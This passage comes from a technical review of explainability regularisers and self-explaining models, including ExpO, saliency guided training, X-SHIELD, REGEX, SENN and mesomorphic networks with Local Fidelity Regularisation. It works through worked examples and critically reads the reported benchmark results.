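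Let r(f, x) be the mean squared error of the best linear explanation around x, computed over the entire neighbourhood instead of a sample. The bound assumes that the variance of the model's outputs within any neighbourhood is at most some constant C. Since the best line with an intercept can't do worse than a flat line at the average, r lies between 0 and C. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent bounded numbers is likely to fall from its expected value, then gives

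E[r(f, x)] ≤ (1/n) Σ r(f, xᵢ) + C · √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The left side is the expected error for a new input, and the first term on the right is the average error over the n known inputs.

With C = 1 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.054 for the 506 houses and 0.0017 for the 515,345 songs. The housing value is roughly as large as the measured error of the regularised housing models, so the guarantee is loose for small datasets. A smoother model has a smaller C and a tighter bound. If the model's slope never exceeds L and the neighbourhood is a ball of radius σ, C is at most 4L²σ².

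The assumption covers neighbourhoods of unseen inputs, so the training data cannot confirm it. The proof also relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which applies only to a function chosen independently of the n inputs, but ExpO chooses f to make r small on its training inputs. A network could in principle be almost linear around those inputs and erratic elsewhere. Ruling this out would require a stronger argument that accounts for how many different networks training could have produced. The bound holds as stated if the n inputs played no part in training, and it then describes how far one can trust an average measured on a test set.

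### What the user still has to choose

Defining ExpO-Fidelity requires less domain knowledge than marking irrelevant features or choosing a chemical similarity measure. Plumb and colleagues say it requires none, but the user still has to decide what counts as a small change to an input, and that decision determines which model behaviour is penalised.

The experiments draw neighbours from a normal distribution around x with the same standard deviation σ for every feature. This makes sense only if the features have comparable scales. With raw data, σ = 0.5 would mean half a dollar of income and half a room. If the features are standardised, it means half of each feature's standard deviation. This is a reasonable default, but a change of half a standard deviation in age may not be as important as the same change in a blood value.

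Plumb and colleagues set σ to 0.5 for the training penalty and 0.1 for the test scores. They chose 0.5 because it gave slightly more accurate and more interpretable models, and they describe it as very large in their analysis of the housing data. If the features are standardised, a typical neighbour drawn with σ = 0.5 is about a third as far from x as a typical data point, however many features there are. The penalty therefore encourages linearity over a substantial part of the data, which helps to explain why the coefficients for the wines are nearly constant.

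A narrower training neighbourhood would allow more curvature but would also weaken the penalty. For the function x² from the earlier example, the best line's error is 2σ⁴. Reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.1 divides this error by 625, so the regularisation weight γ would have to be 625 times larger to have a comparable effect. If the width changes and γ is not retuned, the regulariser can lose almost all its effect. The width used for testing mattered less. On the housing data, LIME's error rose only slightly as the test neighbourhood grew, which is consistent with the error being mostly an offset.

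The shape of the neighbourhood involves assumptions too. Adding independent noise to each feature ignores the relations between features, so a sampled house can combine values that never occur together. A feature that takes only the values 0 and 1 may come out as 0.4 on its original scale. ExpO then partly trains the network to be linear on inputs that don't exist. LIME-style explainers have the same weakness when they sample this way, and matching their neighbourhood in training improves the score whether or not the samples are realistic. Changing related features together, for example, could produce more plausible neighbours, but this requires domain knowledge.

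## Penalising reliance on features the model ranks as unimportant

ExpO-Fidelity relies on small numerical changes to the input, which mean little to people when made to an image and can't be made to a word. A second family of regularisers instead hides image patches or whole words, a change people can easily understand. During training, these methods rank the features of each input by the model's own gradients, hide the lowest-ranked ones, and penalise the model if its output changes. They need no annotation.

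### How saliency guided training works

Most of these methods build on saliency guided training, by Ismail and colleagues. For each batch, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Compute the derivative of the model's output with respect to every input feature.
2. Sort the features by the size of the derivative, ignoring its sign.
3. Replace the k lowest-ranked features, which gives a masked copy x̃ of the input x.
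4. Run the network on x̃ as well as on x.
5. Update the weights to reduce

L(f(x), y) + λ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)).

L is the prediction loss and λ the regularisation weight. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_c · log(p_c / q_c), where p_c and q_c are the probabilities of class c for the full and the masked input. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The ranking is recomputed for the next batch because the weights have changed.

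Suppose a two-class model has the score 2x₁ + 0.3x₂, which a logistic function turns into a probability. At x = (1, 1) the score is 2.3 and the probability is 0.909. The second feature has the smaller derivative, so the algorithm hides it, say by setting it to 0. The probability falls to 0.881 and the divergence is 0.0040. Reducing the weight of x₂ from 0.3 to 0.1 would lower the divergence to about 0.0005, so gradient descent shrinks that weight. Hiding x₁ would give a divergence of 0.28, but the algorithm never hides x₁ as long as it ranks first.

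A deep network has no single weight to shrink, but the effect should be similar. If the output stays the same whatever value replaces a feature, its derivative with respect to that feature is zero. This holds only if the replacement values vary. With a single fixed replacement, the output could be the same at the original and replacement values but rise and fall between them, with a steep slope at the original.

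The gradient ranking can be wrong. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂, capped at 1, and both features equal 1. Both derivatives are zero, although hiding both features would lower the output from 1 to 0. If the algorithm hides both, the penalty changes the network until those features matter less, rather than correcting the ranking.

For images and time series, Ismail and colleagues replace each hidden value with a random one from the feature's range. Words have no such range, so they tried five kinds of replacement for text. Their main method substitutes the previous high-ranked word, which preserves sentence structure. If "little" ranks low in "wonderful little film", the masked copy reads "wonderful wonderful film". This hides "little" but may also strengthen the remaining evidence.

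The choice of replacement values determines what the model learns to ignore. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains a network to select a small set of features that is enough for its prediction. It describes three ways to fill in the other features: fixed baseline values, random values that fit the features kept, and the values that an adversary finds most damaging. Random pixel values are closest to the second option, but they don't depend on the pixels that remain.

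The user also has to choose k for each dataset. Most pixels in pictures of handwritten digits are empty background, so a large share can be removed, but the share may need to be smaller for photographs.

### Results on the ERASER benchmark

Ismail and colleagues tested the method on three text datasets from ERASER, using a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. In Movie Reviews, the network decides whether a review is positive. In FEVER, it decides whether a passage supports or refutes a claim, and in e-SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers trained networks with and without the penalty and compared the resulting word rankings.

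On Movie Reviews with plain gradients, both scores improved. Comprehensiveness, the average drop in the predicted class's probability when the top-ranked words are deleted, rose from 0.200 to 0.240. Sufficiency, the average drop when only those words are kept, fell from 0.042 to 0.013.

The gain in sufficiency is less surprising than the gain in comprehensiveness, because the penalty trains the network to keep its output when low-ranked words are removed. The gain in comprehensiveness is more interesting because no term in the loss rewards a larger change in output when the top-ranked words are removed, but it is also fairly small.

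Both scores can improve even if the explanation stays the same. In the two-feature example, suppose training doubles the weight of x₁ to 4 and leaves x₂ alone. The ranking and the effect of x₂ on the score don't change, but the model becomes more confident, with a probability of 0.987. If the rationale is x₁, sufficiency improves from 0.028 to 0.005 and comprehensiveness from 0.33 to 0.41. The KL penalty also falls, from 0.0040 to 0.0007. We therefore can't determine from the two ERASER scores how much of the improvement on Movie Reviews came from better rankings and how much from more confident predictions.

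On FEVER and e-SNLI the scores changed little. On both, a random ranking of the words had better sufficiency than the gradient ranking from the regularised network, meaning that random words preserved the prediction better than the supposedly important ones. A small change in sufficiency there is therefore poor evidence about the explanations, and the evidence for saliency guided training on text comes mostly from the movie reviews.

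### Does it matter which features the method hides?

Hiding parts of an input during training might help regardless of which parts are hidden. Sevillano, Luengo and Herrera (2025) included a control for this in *X-SHIELD*. Their method divides each image into 64 equal squares, ranks them by gradient, and fills the lowest-ranked ones with the image's average colour. The control, R-SHIELD, does the same to randomly chosen squares. In the main experiments, both methods hid between 3% and 24% of the image, or about 2 to 15 squares, because hiding more made the networks learn worse.

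X-SHIELD also differs from saliency guided training in its penalty, which adds up the KL divergence in both directions:

KL(f(x̃) ‖ f(x)) + KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)).

Sevillano and colleagues say that this balances the influence of the full and the masked input. When the output changes only slightly, the two divergences are close, so adding the second is much like doubling the regularisation weight. In the two-feature model, for example, hiding x₂ gives divergences of 0.0040 and 0.0044. They differ more when the output changes a lot. Hiding x₁ gives 0.28 in one direction and 0.39 in the other.

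The experiments cover seven image datasets and two networks from the EfficientNet family. Sevillano and colleagues ran LIME ten times on each of 300 test images, using the same division into 64 squares and 1,000 masked variants per explanation. They scored the explanations with REVEL, their own set of five metrics, where higher is better for each. The last column gives the winner according to their statistical test.

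| REVEL metric | What it measures | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Local concordance | Agreement with the model on the explained image | X-SHIELD |
| Local fidelity | Agreement with the model in the neighbourhood | X-SHIELD |
| Prescriptivity | Agreement on the closest variant that the model puts in another class | R-SHIELD |
| Conciseness | How few squares carry most of the importance | X-SHIELD |
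| Robustness | Agreement among repeated explanations of the same image | X-SHIELD |

Informed masking thus beat random masking on four of the five metrics, but the differences may be small. Both methods scored close to the maximum on local concordance and local fidelity, and Sevillano and colleagues attach little importance to the difference on those two metrics. They show the scores only as plots. With hundreds of images per dataset, even a slight difference can be statistically significant.

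The result for prescriptivity is unclear. Sevillano and colleagues describe the plots as showing a higher median for X-SHIELD on every dataset, but their test favours R-SHIELD. Some extreme values worsened X-SHIELD's performance, which might explain the conflict, though the paper doesn't resolve it. It plausibly attributes R-SHIELD's advantage to random masking, which also hides important squares, so the network is trained on more of the changes that could move an image into another class.

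The gains in conciseness and robustness are clearer, but neither metric measures whether an explanation is correct. REVEL's robustness metric compares several LIME explanations of the same image, which differ only because LIME draws its variants of the image at random, whereas the stability error S compares explanations of different inputs.

The biggest gap is that the REVEL comparison includes no network trained without a regulariser. According to the abstract, comparing models with and without X-SHIELD showed an improvement in explainability, but that comparison covers only accuracy and loss. The LIME results support hiding low-ranked squares rather than random ones, but they don't show that either method improves LIME's explanations over ordinary training.

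X-SHIELD and R-SHIELD did not differ significantly in accuracy. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) found something similar with a method that trains a model so that its saliency maps match a given mask. The method improved performance over training without such guidance even when the mask was just the brightness of each pixel. A gain in performance is therefore weak evidence that a method has identified the right features.

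### REGEX combines masking with smoothness

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, combine three penalties in a method for text called REGEX:

- The first shrinks the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the input.
- The second looks for the small shift of the word vectors that changes the output most, and penalises that change. This is called virtual adversarial training.
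- The third scores the words with Integrated Gradients and hides the lowest-ranked 15%. It then penalises the gap between these scores and the network's attention weights, which describe how strongly the network draws on each word. It does so for both the full and the masked text.

Li and colleagues use Integrated Gradients because an ordinary gradient may be close to zero once the output has levelled off, as in the capped sum above. Their third penalty compares attention with importance scores, whereas saliency guided training compares two outputs. This penalty therefore requires a network with attention, so REGEX as a whole is not model-agnostic.

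Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on six sets of reviews, with and without REGEX, and ranked the words with five attribution methods. The table shows two of these methods on SST (sentences from film reviews) and AmazInstr (reviews of musical instruments). The attribution method DeepLift compares each neuron's activation with a reference value. They rescaled both scores, including sufficiency, so that higher is better.

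| Dataset and ranking | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, REGEX | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, REGEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, random | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| SST, Integrated Gradients | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| SST, DeepLift | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AmazInstr, random | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| AmazInstr, Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
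| AmazInstr, DeepLift | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

The gains on SST are substantial and don't extend to the random ranking. On AmazInstr, however, the sufficiency of random words rose from 0.16 to 0.52, meaning the network had become much better at keeping its prediction with most of the words removed, whichever words remained. This accounts for most of the apparent gain with Integrated Gradients, whose lead over the random ranking grew only from 0.01 to 0.06. DeepLift's ranking did improve, as its lead grew from 0.05 to 0.30.

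Comprehensiveness fell on AmazInstr with Integrated Gradients and on all three Amazon datasets with attention weights, although the abstract says that REGEX improves the fidelity metrics in all settings.

Li and colleagues also trained versions without some of the penalties on SST, and the masking part turned out to contribute little. These are the comprehensiveness scores with DeepLift:

| Training | Comprehensiveness |
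|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 |
| Masking and attention penalty only | 0.17 |
| Smoothness penalties only | 0.44 |
| All three penalties | 0.52 |

With the masking and attention penalty alone, comprehensiveness was lower than with ordinary training for all five attribution methods, and sufficiency was about the same. With only the two smoothness penalties, both scores were mostly far better than with ordinary training, and otherwise at least close. The masking part helped when added to the others. But these results come from one dataset and are noisy. For instance, removing just one of the smoothness penalties lowered DeepLift's sufficiency more than removing both.

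REGEX also made explanations more consistent between networks trained from different random starting points. Li and colleagues compared four networks in pairs, using the quarter of words ranked most important for each network. The average overlap, meaning the number of shared words divided by the number in either list, was 0.49 with REGEX and 0.36 without.

Each word enters the network as a vector, so a masking method for text must combine hundreds of derivatives into one importance score per word. The way it combines them can change the results. In a version of REGEX that used plain gradients for the ranking, DeepLift's sufficiency was 0.48 when Li and colleagues averaged the derivatives and 0.65 when they used the length of the vector of derivatives. Averaging lets positive and negative derivatives cancel out.

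More recent work on images also suggests that smoothness helps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training, which trains on inputs altered to mislead the network, produces sharper but sometimes unstable saliency maps. Adding a blur filter to the network's intermediate layers during this training made the maps more stable. They stayed sparse and did no worse on a removal test called ROAD.

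### Successors from 2025 and 2026

The newer methods SMOOT and HLGM keep the masking step but choose the masks more adaptively. *Resource-efficient medical image classification for edge devices* (2025) also uses adaptive masking, for medical images.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026), in *SaliencyDecor*, argue that masking does not remove one cause of noisy maps, which is correlation between features inside the network. If two internal features always take the same value, the network can split the weight between them in any proportion without changing its output, and the gradient spreads over both. SaliencyDecor whitens the internal features, which makes them uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, and penalises any remaining correlation. Otherwise it works much like saliency guided training, hiding 25% of the input.

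On handwritten digits, Karkehabadi and colleagues removed pixels in order of importance and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. The area was 5,353 for an ordinary network, 4,459 with saliency guided training and 3,707 with SaliencyDecor, a further reduction of 17%. These figures are encouraging, but a network that loses accuracy easily when any pixels are missing would also have a low area. Comparing each network's area with its area when pixels are removed in random order, as in the REGEX experiments, would separate this sensitivity from the quality of the ranking.

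Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC) trains explanations without using annotations or hiding low-ranked features. The explainer Grad-CAM produces a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network. CGC crops or flips an image and trains the network so that the heat map changes in the same way. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) tests CGC on 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients with tumours. The table shows averages over five splits of the patients.

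| Score | Ordinary | CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest pixel lies in the tumour (higher is better) | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the heat map in the tumour (higher is better) | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heat maps moved towards the tumours, but the removal tests give conflicting results on whether they became more faithful. The differences in insertion and deletion are also no larger than the variation between the splits. Earlier work had shown that a model can predict the type of tumour in this dataset from parts of the scan outside the tumour. A heat map that concentrates on the tumour may therefore look better to a doctor while leaving out evidence that the network uses.

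### Shortcuts that rank highly

If a network relies on an irrelevant feature, that feature has a large gradient, so a method that hides low-ranked features does not hide it. *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in networks trained to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Some of the networks relied on tags at the edge of the image. In the examples they show, saliency guided training removed some irrelevant regions from the heat maps but not the tags. To address this, they hide the lowest-ranked pixels and then slightly alter the remaining image in the direction that most increases the prediction loss. The resulting maps agreed better with radiologists' markings, though the evidence for this is a few selected images.

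Masking can work against shortcuts when the mask comes from outside the model. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, pasted pictures of clothing onto unrelated backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that often indicated the class. Since they had built the images themselves, they knew exactly which pixels belonged to the clothing. They compared two main kinds of training:

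- Training on copies that show only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average when the shortcut no longer matched the class.
- Penalising saliency outside the clothing, or training the map to match its outline, raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. But it moved up to 14 points more of the saliency onto the clothing.

Neither reliably improved fidelity in removal tests. The first kind worked best when the mask could remove the shortcut completely, and helped less when the shortcut was a tint over the entire image, including the clothing.

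Saliency guided training resembles the first kind, except that the mask comes from the model's own gradients. The coloured square would rank highly in a network that relied on it, so it would remain visible in every masked copy. Without annotation, the method can make a network ignore features that already rank as minor, but it provides no way to identify which of the major features are wrong.

### Comparison with local-linearity penalties

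Masking penalties and ExpO-Fidelity change different properties of a model. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁² + 0.1x₂ and the input is (1, 1). The derivatives there are 6 and 0.1, so a masking method hides x₂. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it sets x₂ to 0 and penalises the squared change in output, and that ExpO-Fidelity uses a neighbourhood with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Model | ExpO-Fidelity penalty | Masking penalty |
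|---|---|---|
| 3x₁² + 0.1x₂ | 1.125 | 0.01 |
| 3x₁² | 1.125 | 0 |
| 6x₁ − 3 + 0.1x₂ | 0 | 0.01 |

Masking removes the model's reliance on the minor feature but doesn't straighten the curve. A saliency map of the second model correctly gives x₂ no importance, but a linear explanation such as LIME's fits as badly as before. ExpO-Fidelity straightens the curve without removing the minor feature, so LIME's explanation fits better but the saliency map is no cleaner.

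ExpO-Stability, the version of ExpO for images, is closer to masking because it also penalises changes in output. However, it makes tiny changes to all pixels and so shrinks the gradients of the important ones too, whereas masking makes large changes to a few pixels and does not directly constrain the rest.

For images, LIME describes the effect of hiding patches, so masking may help it more than the example suggests, because the coefficients of unimportant patches ought to be close to zero. But a linear explanation also requires the effects of the important patches to add up. Suppose a network recognises a cat from either its face or its tail. Hiding one of them changes nothing, while hiding both changes the prediction, and no linear model can represent that exactly. Hiding a few background squares during training does not change this interaction.

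## The case for building the explanation into the model

Regularisers narrow the gap between a black box and its explanation but don't close it. If a network recognises a cat from either its face or its tail, no linear explanation fits it, even if it was trained with a regulariser. Advocates of inherently interpretable models see any such gap as a reason to avoid separate explanations, at least when the stakes are high.

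### Rudin's argument

The best-known statement of this view is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong", meaning that a separate explanation must differ from the black box in some cases. An explanation that matched it in every case could replace it. If the two agree 90% of the time, a judge or doctor can't tell whether the case at hand belongs to the other 10%.

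An exact explanation of the whole model could replace it, but a local explanation can be exact without doing so. The function |x| equals x for all positive inputs, so the line y = x matches it exactly around x = 2 but has the wrong slope around x = −2. The user still has to know how far from the input the explanation holds.

Second, Rudin argues that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs using different features from the model's. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores. Race had an effect in that model even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that age and criminal history are correlated with race. A linear model may therefore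 give weight to race because it fits the other two features badly, even if COMPAS never uses race directly.

LIME would be less likely to make this mistake, because it changes features independently. If a model doesn't use race, changing race alone doesn't change its output. But LIME has to run the model on altered inputs, which outsiders usually can't do with a proprietary system. MAPLE fits its line to real data points, where correlated features move together, so it is more likely to make the mistake.

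Rudin also objects that saliency maps show which part of an image a network uses but not how it uses it. In one example, the maps that explain a picture of a dog as "Siberian husky" and as "transverse flute" look almost the same. A regulariser that makes the maps cleaner doesn't add this information.

The alternative is a model with a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, a formula with few terms, or a function whose output never falls as a certain feature rises. Rudin points to a model that predicts rearrest using three rules about age and past crimes and is as accurate as COMPAS. People can check such a model directly, whereas with a black box and an explainer they have two models to troubleshoot.

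Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily makes a model less accurate, and more recent work repeats this argument mainly for tabular data with meaningful features. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) accepts the argument for tabular data but contrasts such data with images and text. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) repeats the warning that post-hoc approximations can mislead, and favours interpretable models in high-stakes areas.

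### Self-explaining neural networks

A list of three rules can't classify photographs, so some researchers design neural networks that output an explanation with each prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) groups these designs by whether their explanations consist of feature attributions, functions, concepts, typical examples or rules.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from linear regression and let the coefficients change with the input. Their self-explaining neural network, or SENN, computes

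f(x) = θ₁(x) · h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x) · hₖ(x).

Each h is a concept, and each θ is a relevance score that a neural network calculates for this input. The concepts and scores are the explanation. In the simplest version, the concepts are the input features. For images, the network can learn a small number of concepts, and people work out what each one means by looking at the training images that activate it most. On handwritten digits, one learned concept seemed to correspond to diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens.

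The terms always add up to the model's output, so the point-fidelity error is zero. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warn, however, that without further constraints this model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. For instance, the earlier function x² can be written as θ(x) · x with θ(x) = x. At x = 1, the explanation gives a coefficient of 1, although the true slope is 2. Over the neighbourhood with σ = 0.5, its neighbourhood-fidelity error is σ² + 3σ⁴ = 0.4375, compared with 0.1875 for the tangent.

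SENN's training loss therefore includes a penalty on the size of

∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x),

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output and J(x) contains the derivatives of the concepts with respect to the input features. If the concepts are the features themselves, this is the gap between the model's gradient and the reported coefficients. For x² at x = 1, the gap is 2 − 1 = 1.

In this example, the function determines the coefficient, so training can lower the penalty only by changing the function, ultimately into a straight line through the origin. Adding an offset that varies with the input lets the network represent x² as −x² + 2x · x, where the coefficient 2x is the correct slope and the penalty is zero. The explanation is then the tangent, which may still fit badly further from the input. SENN thus needs its own interpretability regulariser, which works only with SENN's architecture.

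### The comparison with ExpO

Plumb and colleagues compared SENN with ExpO-Fidelity on a two-class breast cancer dataset. They trained one ExpO model with the penalty tuned for accuracy, and another with a penalty strong enough to bring its accuracy down to SENN's. They then ran LIME and MAPLE on all three models. The table shows averages over ten trials. Lower is better in every column except accuracy.

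| Model | Accuracy | NF with LIME | NF with MAPLE | S with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpO, tuned for accuracy | 99% | 0.1 | 0.039 | 0.0024 |
| ExpO, stronger penalty | 92% | 0.0035 | 0.0014 | 0.000024 |
| SENN | 92% | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.00075 |

At equal accuracy, MAPLE and LIME both described the ExpO model better than they described SENN. A second, more accurate ExpO model made about an eighth as many mistakes as SENN but was harder to explain. Plumb and colleagues read its MAPLE score of 0.039 as an error of around 4% in the predicted probability, which they consider probably acceptable. But the score, NF, is a squared error, so the typical error is about 20 percentage points for MAPLE and about 32 for LIME. Explanations that far off would be of little use to a doctor who wants to know what would change a prediction.

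SENN's accuracy here may not be typical. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that it performed on a par with ordinary networks on their own benchmarks.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Plumb and colleagues rejected the set-up: "Nobody should apply LIME to SENNs." The reviewer argued that SENN already supplies an explanation, and that this explanation is perfectly accurate by definition. The first point is right. Someone using SENN would read its own coefficients, so it doesn't matter much how well LIME approximates them.

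The second part is true only at the explained input. As x² shows, SENN's coefficients can match the output exactly at one point and predict badly nearby, so they need testing over a neighbourhood too. Plumb and colleagues ran this test and found that SENN's own explanations had an NF of 0.000031 and an S of 0.0021, which they describe as generally comparable to LIME's scores on the strongly regularised ExpO model. But SENN's NF is about 110 times lower, meaning its explanations predicted nearby outputs much better, and its S is almost 90 times higher, meaning they varied more from one input to the next. On this evidence, ExpO is better suited to people who want to use LIME, but the experiment doesn't show that it gives them better explanations than SENN would.

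### When built-in coefficients are wrong

Interpretable mesomorphic networks, which Kadra and colleagues introduced in 2024, are similar to SENN but have no penalty that ties the coefficients to the model's behaviour. A neural network takes a row of a table and outputs an intercept and one weight per feature. The prediction is

f(x) = w₀(x) + w₁(x) · x₁ + … + wₚ(x) · xₚ.

A mesomorphic neural network looks like an ordinary linear regression for each input, and users are meant to read the regression weights as the local effects of the features. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) shows that these weights can be badly wrong even when the predictions are perfect.

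Suppose the true relationship is y = x₁ + 3x₂, so the effects are 1 and 3. At the point (2, 4), the correct output is 2 + 12 = 14. The network could produce the weights 1 and 3, but it could also produce 7 and 0, since 7 × 2 is also 14. If it uses the rule w₁ = (x₁ + 3x₂)/x₁ and w₂ = 0, its predictions are correct for every input where x₁ isn't zero.

The explanation with weights 7 and 0 implies that x₂ has no effect. But if x₂ rises from 4 to 5, the network calculates a new first weight of 8.5, and the output rises from 14 to 17. The model uses the weights to calculate its output, but they don't describe how the output responds to the features.

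The original training method also includes an L1 penalty on the weights, and Hammer and colleagues argue that it encourages such solutions. The penalty wouldn't favour 7 and 0 in this example, because their sum is larger than that of 1 and 3. The pair with the smallest penalty that still gives the right output is 0 and 3.5, which puts all the weight on the feature with the larger value and is also wrong. If every feature is between −1 and 1, the penalty is smallest when the intercept supplies the whole output and the other weights are zero. In the explanation, no feature would then appear to matter.

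### Local Fidelity Regularisation

A direct remedy would be to penalise the squared gap between the weights and the gradient, much as SENN does. At (2, 4), the weights 7 and 0 would get a penalty of (7 − 1)² + (0 − 3)² = 45. Hammer and colleagues decided against this because the gradient of a deep network can fluctuate over tiny distances, and because training would require second derivatives.

Their method, Local Fidelity Regularisation (LFR), instead tests whether the weights for one input can predict the outputs for others nearby. For each training example, it goes through these steps:

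1. Run the network on the example and keep its intercept and weights.
2. Pick a random neighbour from the training data that belongs to the same class or, in a regression, has a similar target value.
3. Create an artificial input at a random position on the straight line between the two.
4. Run the full network on this input, letting it calculate new weights and an output.
5. Predict the same output using the old weights from step 1.
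6. Repeat this for several artificial inputs, average the squared gaps between the two outputs, and add the result to the loss, multiplied by a regularisation weight.

Suppose the example is (2, 4) and the neighbour is (4, 4), where the target is 16. At the midpoint, (3, 4), the network outputs 15. The old weights, 7 and 0, predict 21 there, so the squared gap is 36. The weights 1 and 3 predict 15, so there is no penalty.

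Interpolation is useful because real neighbours can be far apart when a table has many columns. It also makes the artificial inputs more realistic than those of ExpO, which adds independent noise to every feature. But the method can't separate the effects of features that always change together. If x₁ and x₂ always rose by the same amount, weights of 4 and 0, with a suitable intercept, would predict every change just as accurately as weights of 1 and 3.

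Choosing neighbours with similar targets may also weaken the test. If all the neighbours had a target of 14, an intercept of 14 and weights of zero would fit them all. The penalty can detect this kind of collapse only if the outputs vary.

LFR and ExpO-Fidelity both penalise departures from a line. With ExpO, the user reads a different line, which LIME fits after training, whereas with LFR the user reads the same line that was used in the penalty. However, LFR requires a mesomorphic architecture, while ExpO works with any network that gradient descent can train.

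### What the regulariser changed

Hammer and colleagues first tested LFR on data from the formula 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus a little noise, where the true effects are known. They looked at one test input, with x₁ = −0.10 and x₂ = −0.33, using a simple feed-forward network to produce the weights:

| | True value | Without LFR | With LFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Effect of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
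| Effect of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |

Without LFR, the network put nearly everything into the intercept, as the L1 penalty encourages when the features are this small. Its predictions were about as accurate as those of the network with LFR. However, the table covers only one input from one training run, and the problem was milder with TabResNet, a more complex network. Its effects were 0.49 and 0.70 without LFR, and 0.57 and 0.90 with it.

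Hammer and colleagues ran a broader test on XAI-Bench, a benchmark of artificial datasets for which the correct importance of each feature is known. They scored the explanations mainly by scaled infidelity, which is infidelity divided by the variance of the perturbations. This scaling makes it roughly the mean squared error of the estimated slopes. The next table gives averages over ten training runs with TabResNet, and lower values are better.

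| Dataset | Mesomorphic | Mesomorphic with LFR | LIME | SHAP | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 5.98 |
| Smooth nonlinear | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 1.61 | 6.00 |
| Piecewise | 3.95 | 0.13 | 3.20 | 4.38 | 8.81 |

LFR made the biggest difference on the piecewise data, where the target jumps between levels, reducing the error from 3.95 to 0.13. But this result depended heavily on the network that produced the weights. With three other types of network, the error on this dataset fell from 4.47 to 3.45, from 19.11 to 3.61, and from 3.12 to 2.34. The remaining errors are still about as large as LIME's in the table.

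Hammer and colleagues also used four scores that depend mainly on how an explanation ranks the features. With TabResNet on the piecewise data, three of them barely moved relative to their uncertainty:

| Score (higher is better) | Without LFR | With LFR |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Faithfulness after retraining (ROAR) | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Monotonicity after retraining (ROAR) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
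| Correlation with Shapley values | 0.34 | 0.81 |

The correlation with Shapley values improved a lot, but only to about the level LIME reached on its own model (0.82). A ranking can be right even if the sizes of the effects are wrong, so these results don't contradict the fall in scaled infidelity. They suggest that LFR mostly helps people who want to know how much the output will change, and is less useful to those who only want to know which features matter most.

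The comparison with LIME and SHAP is weaker than it looks in the table. Hammer and colleagues ran both explainers on an ordinary TabResNet, while the mesomorphic weights describe a different model. LFR also makes that model more nearly linear between neighbouring data points, so part of the weights' advantage may come from describing an easier function. Running LIME on the network trained with LFR would show how much of the advantage comes from the built-in weights. Scaled infidelity also suits LFR, since LFR trains the weights to predict changes in output, whereas SHAP values aren't slopes.

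### Agreement and validity in language models

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply the built-in approach to text with Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. Like Rudin, they think the trouble starts with explaining a model after training, but they blame the training objective. Ordinary training rewards good predictions but does not reward sensible responses to the changes that explainers make.

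They call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions for a specified set of changes to the model's input or internal state:

- **Agreement:** the importance scores predict the effect of each change to within a chosen tolerance.
- **Validity:** the model's training covered the states that these changes produce.

The mesomorphic weights 7 and 0 violate agreement because they predict no change when x₂ rises by one, but the output rises by 3. Greying out pixels can violate validity because the altered images don't look like the training data.

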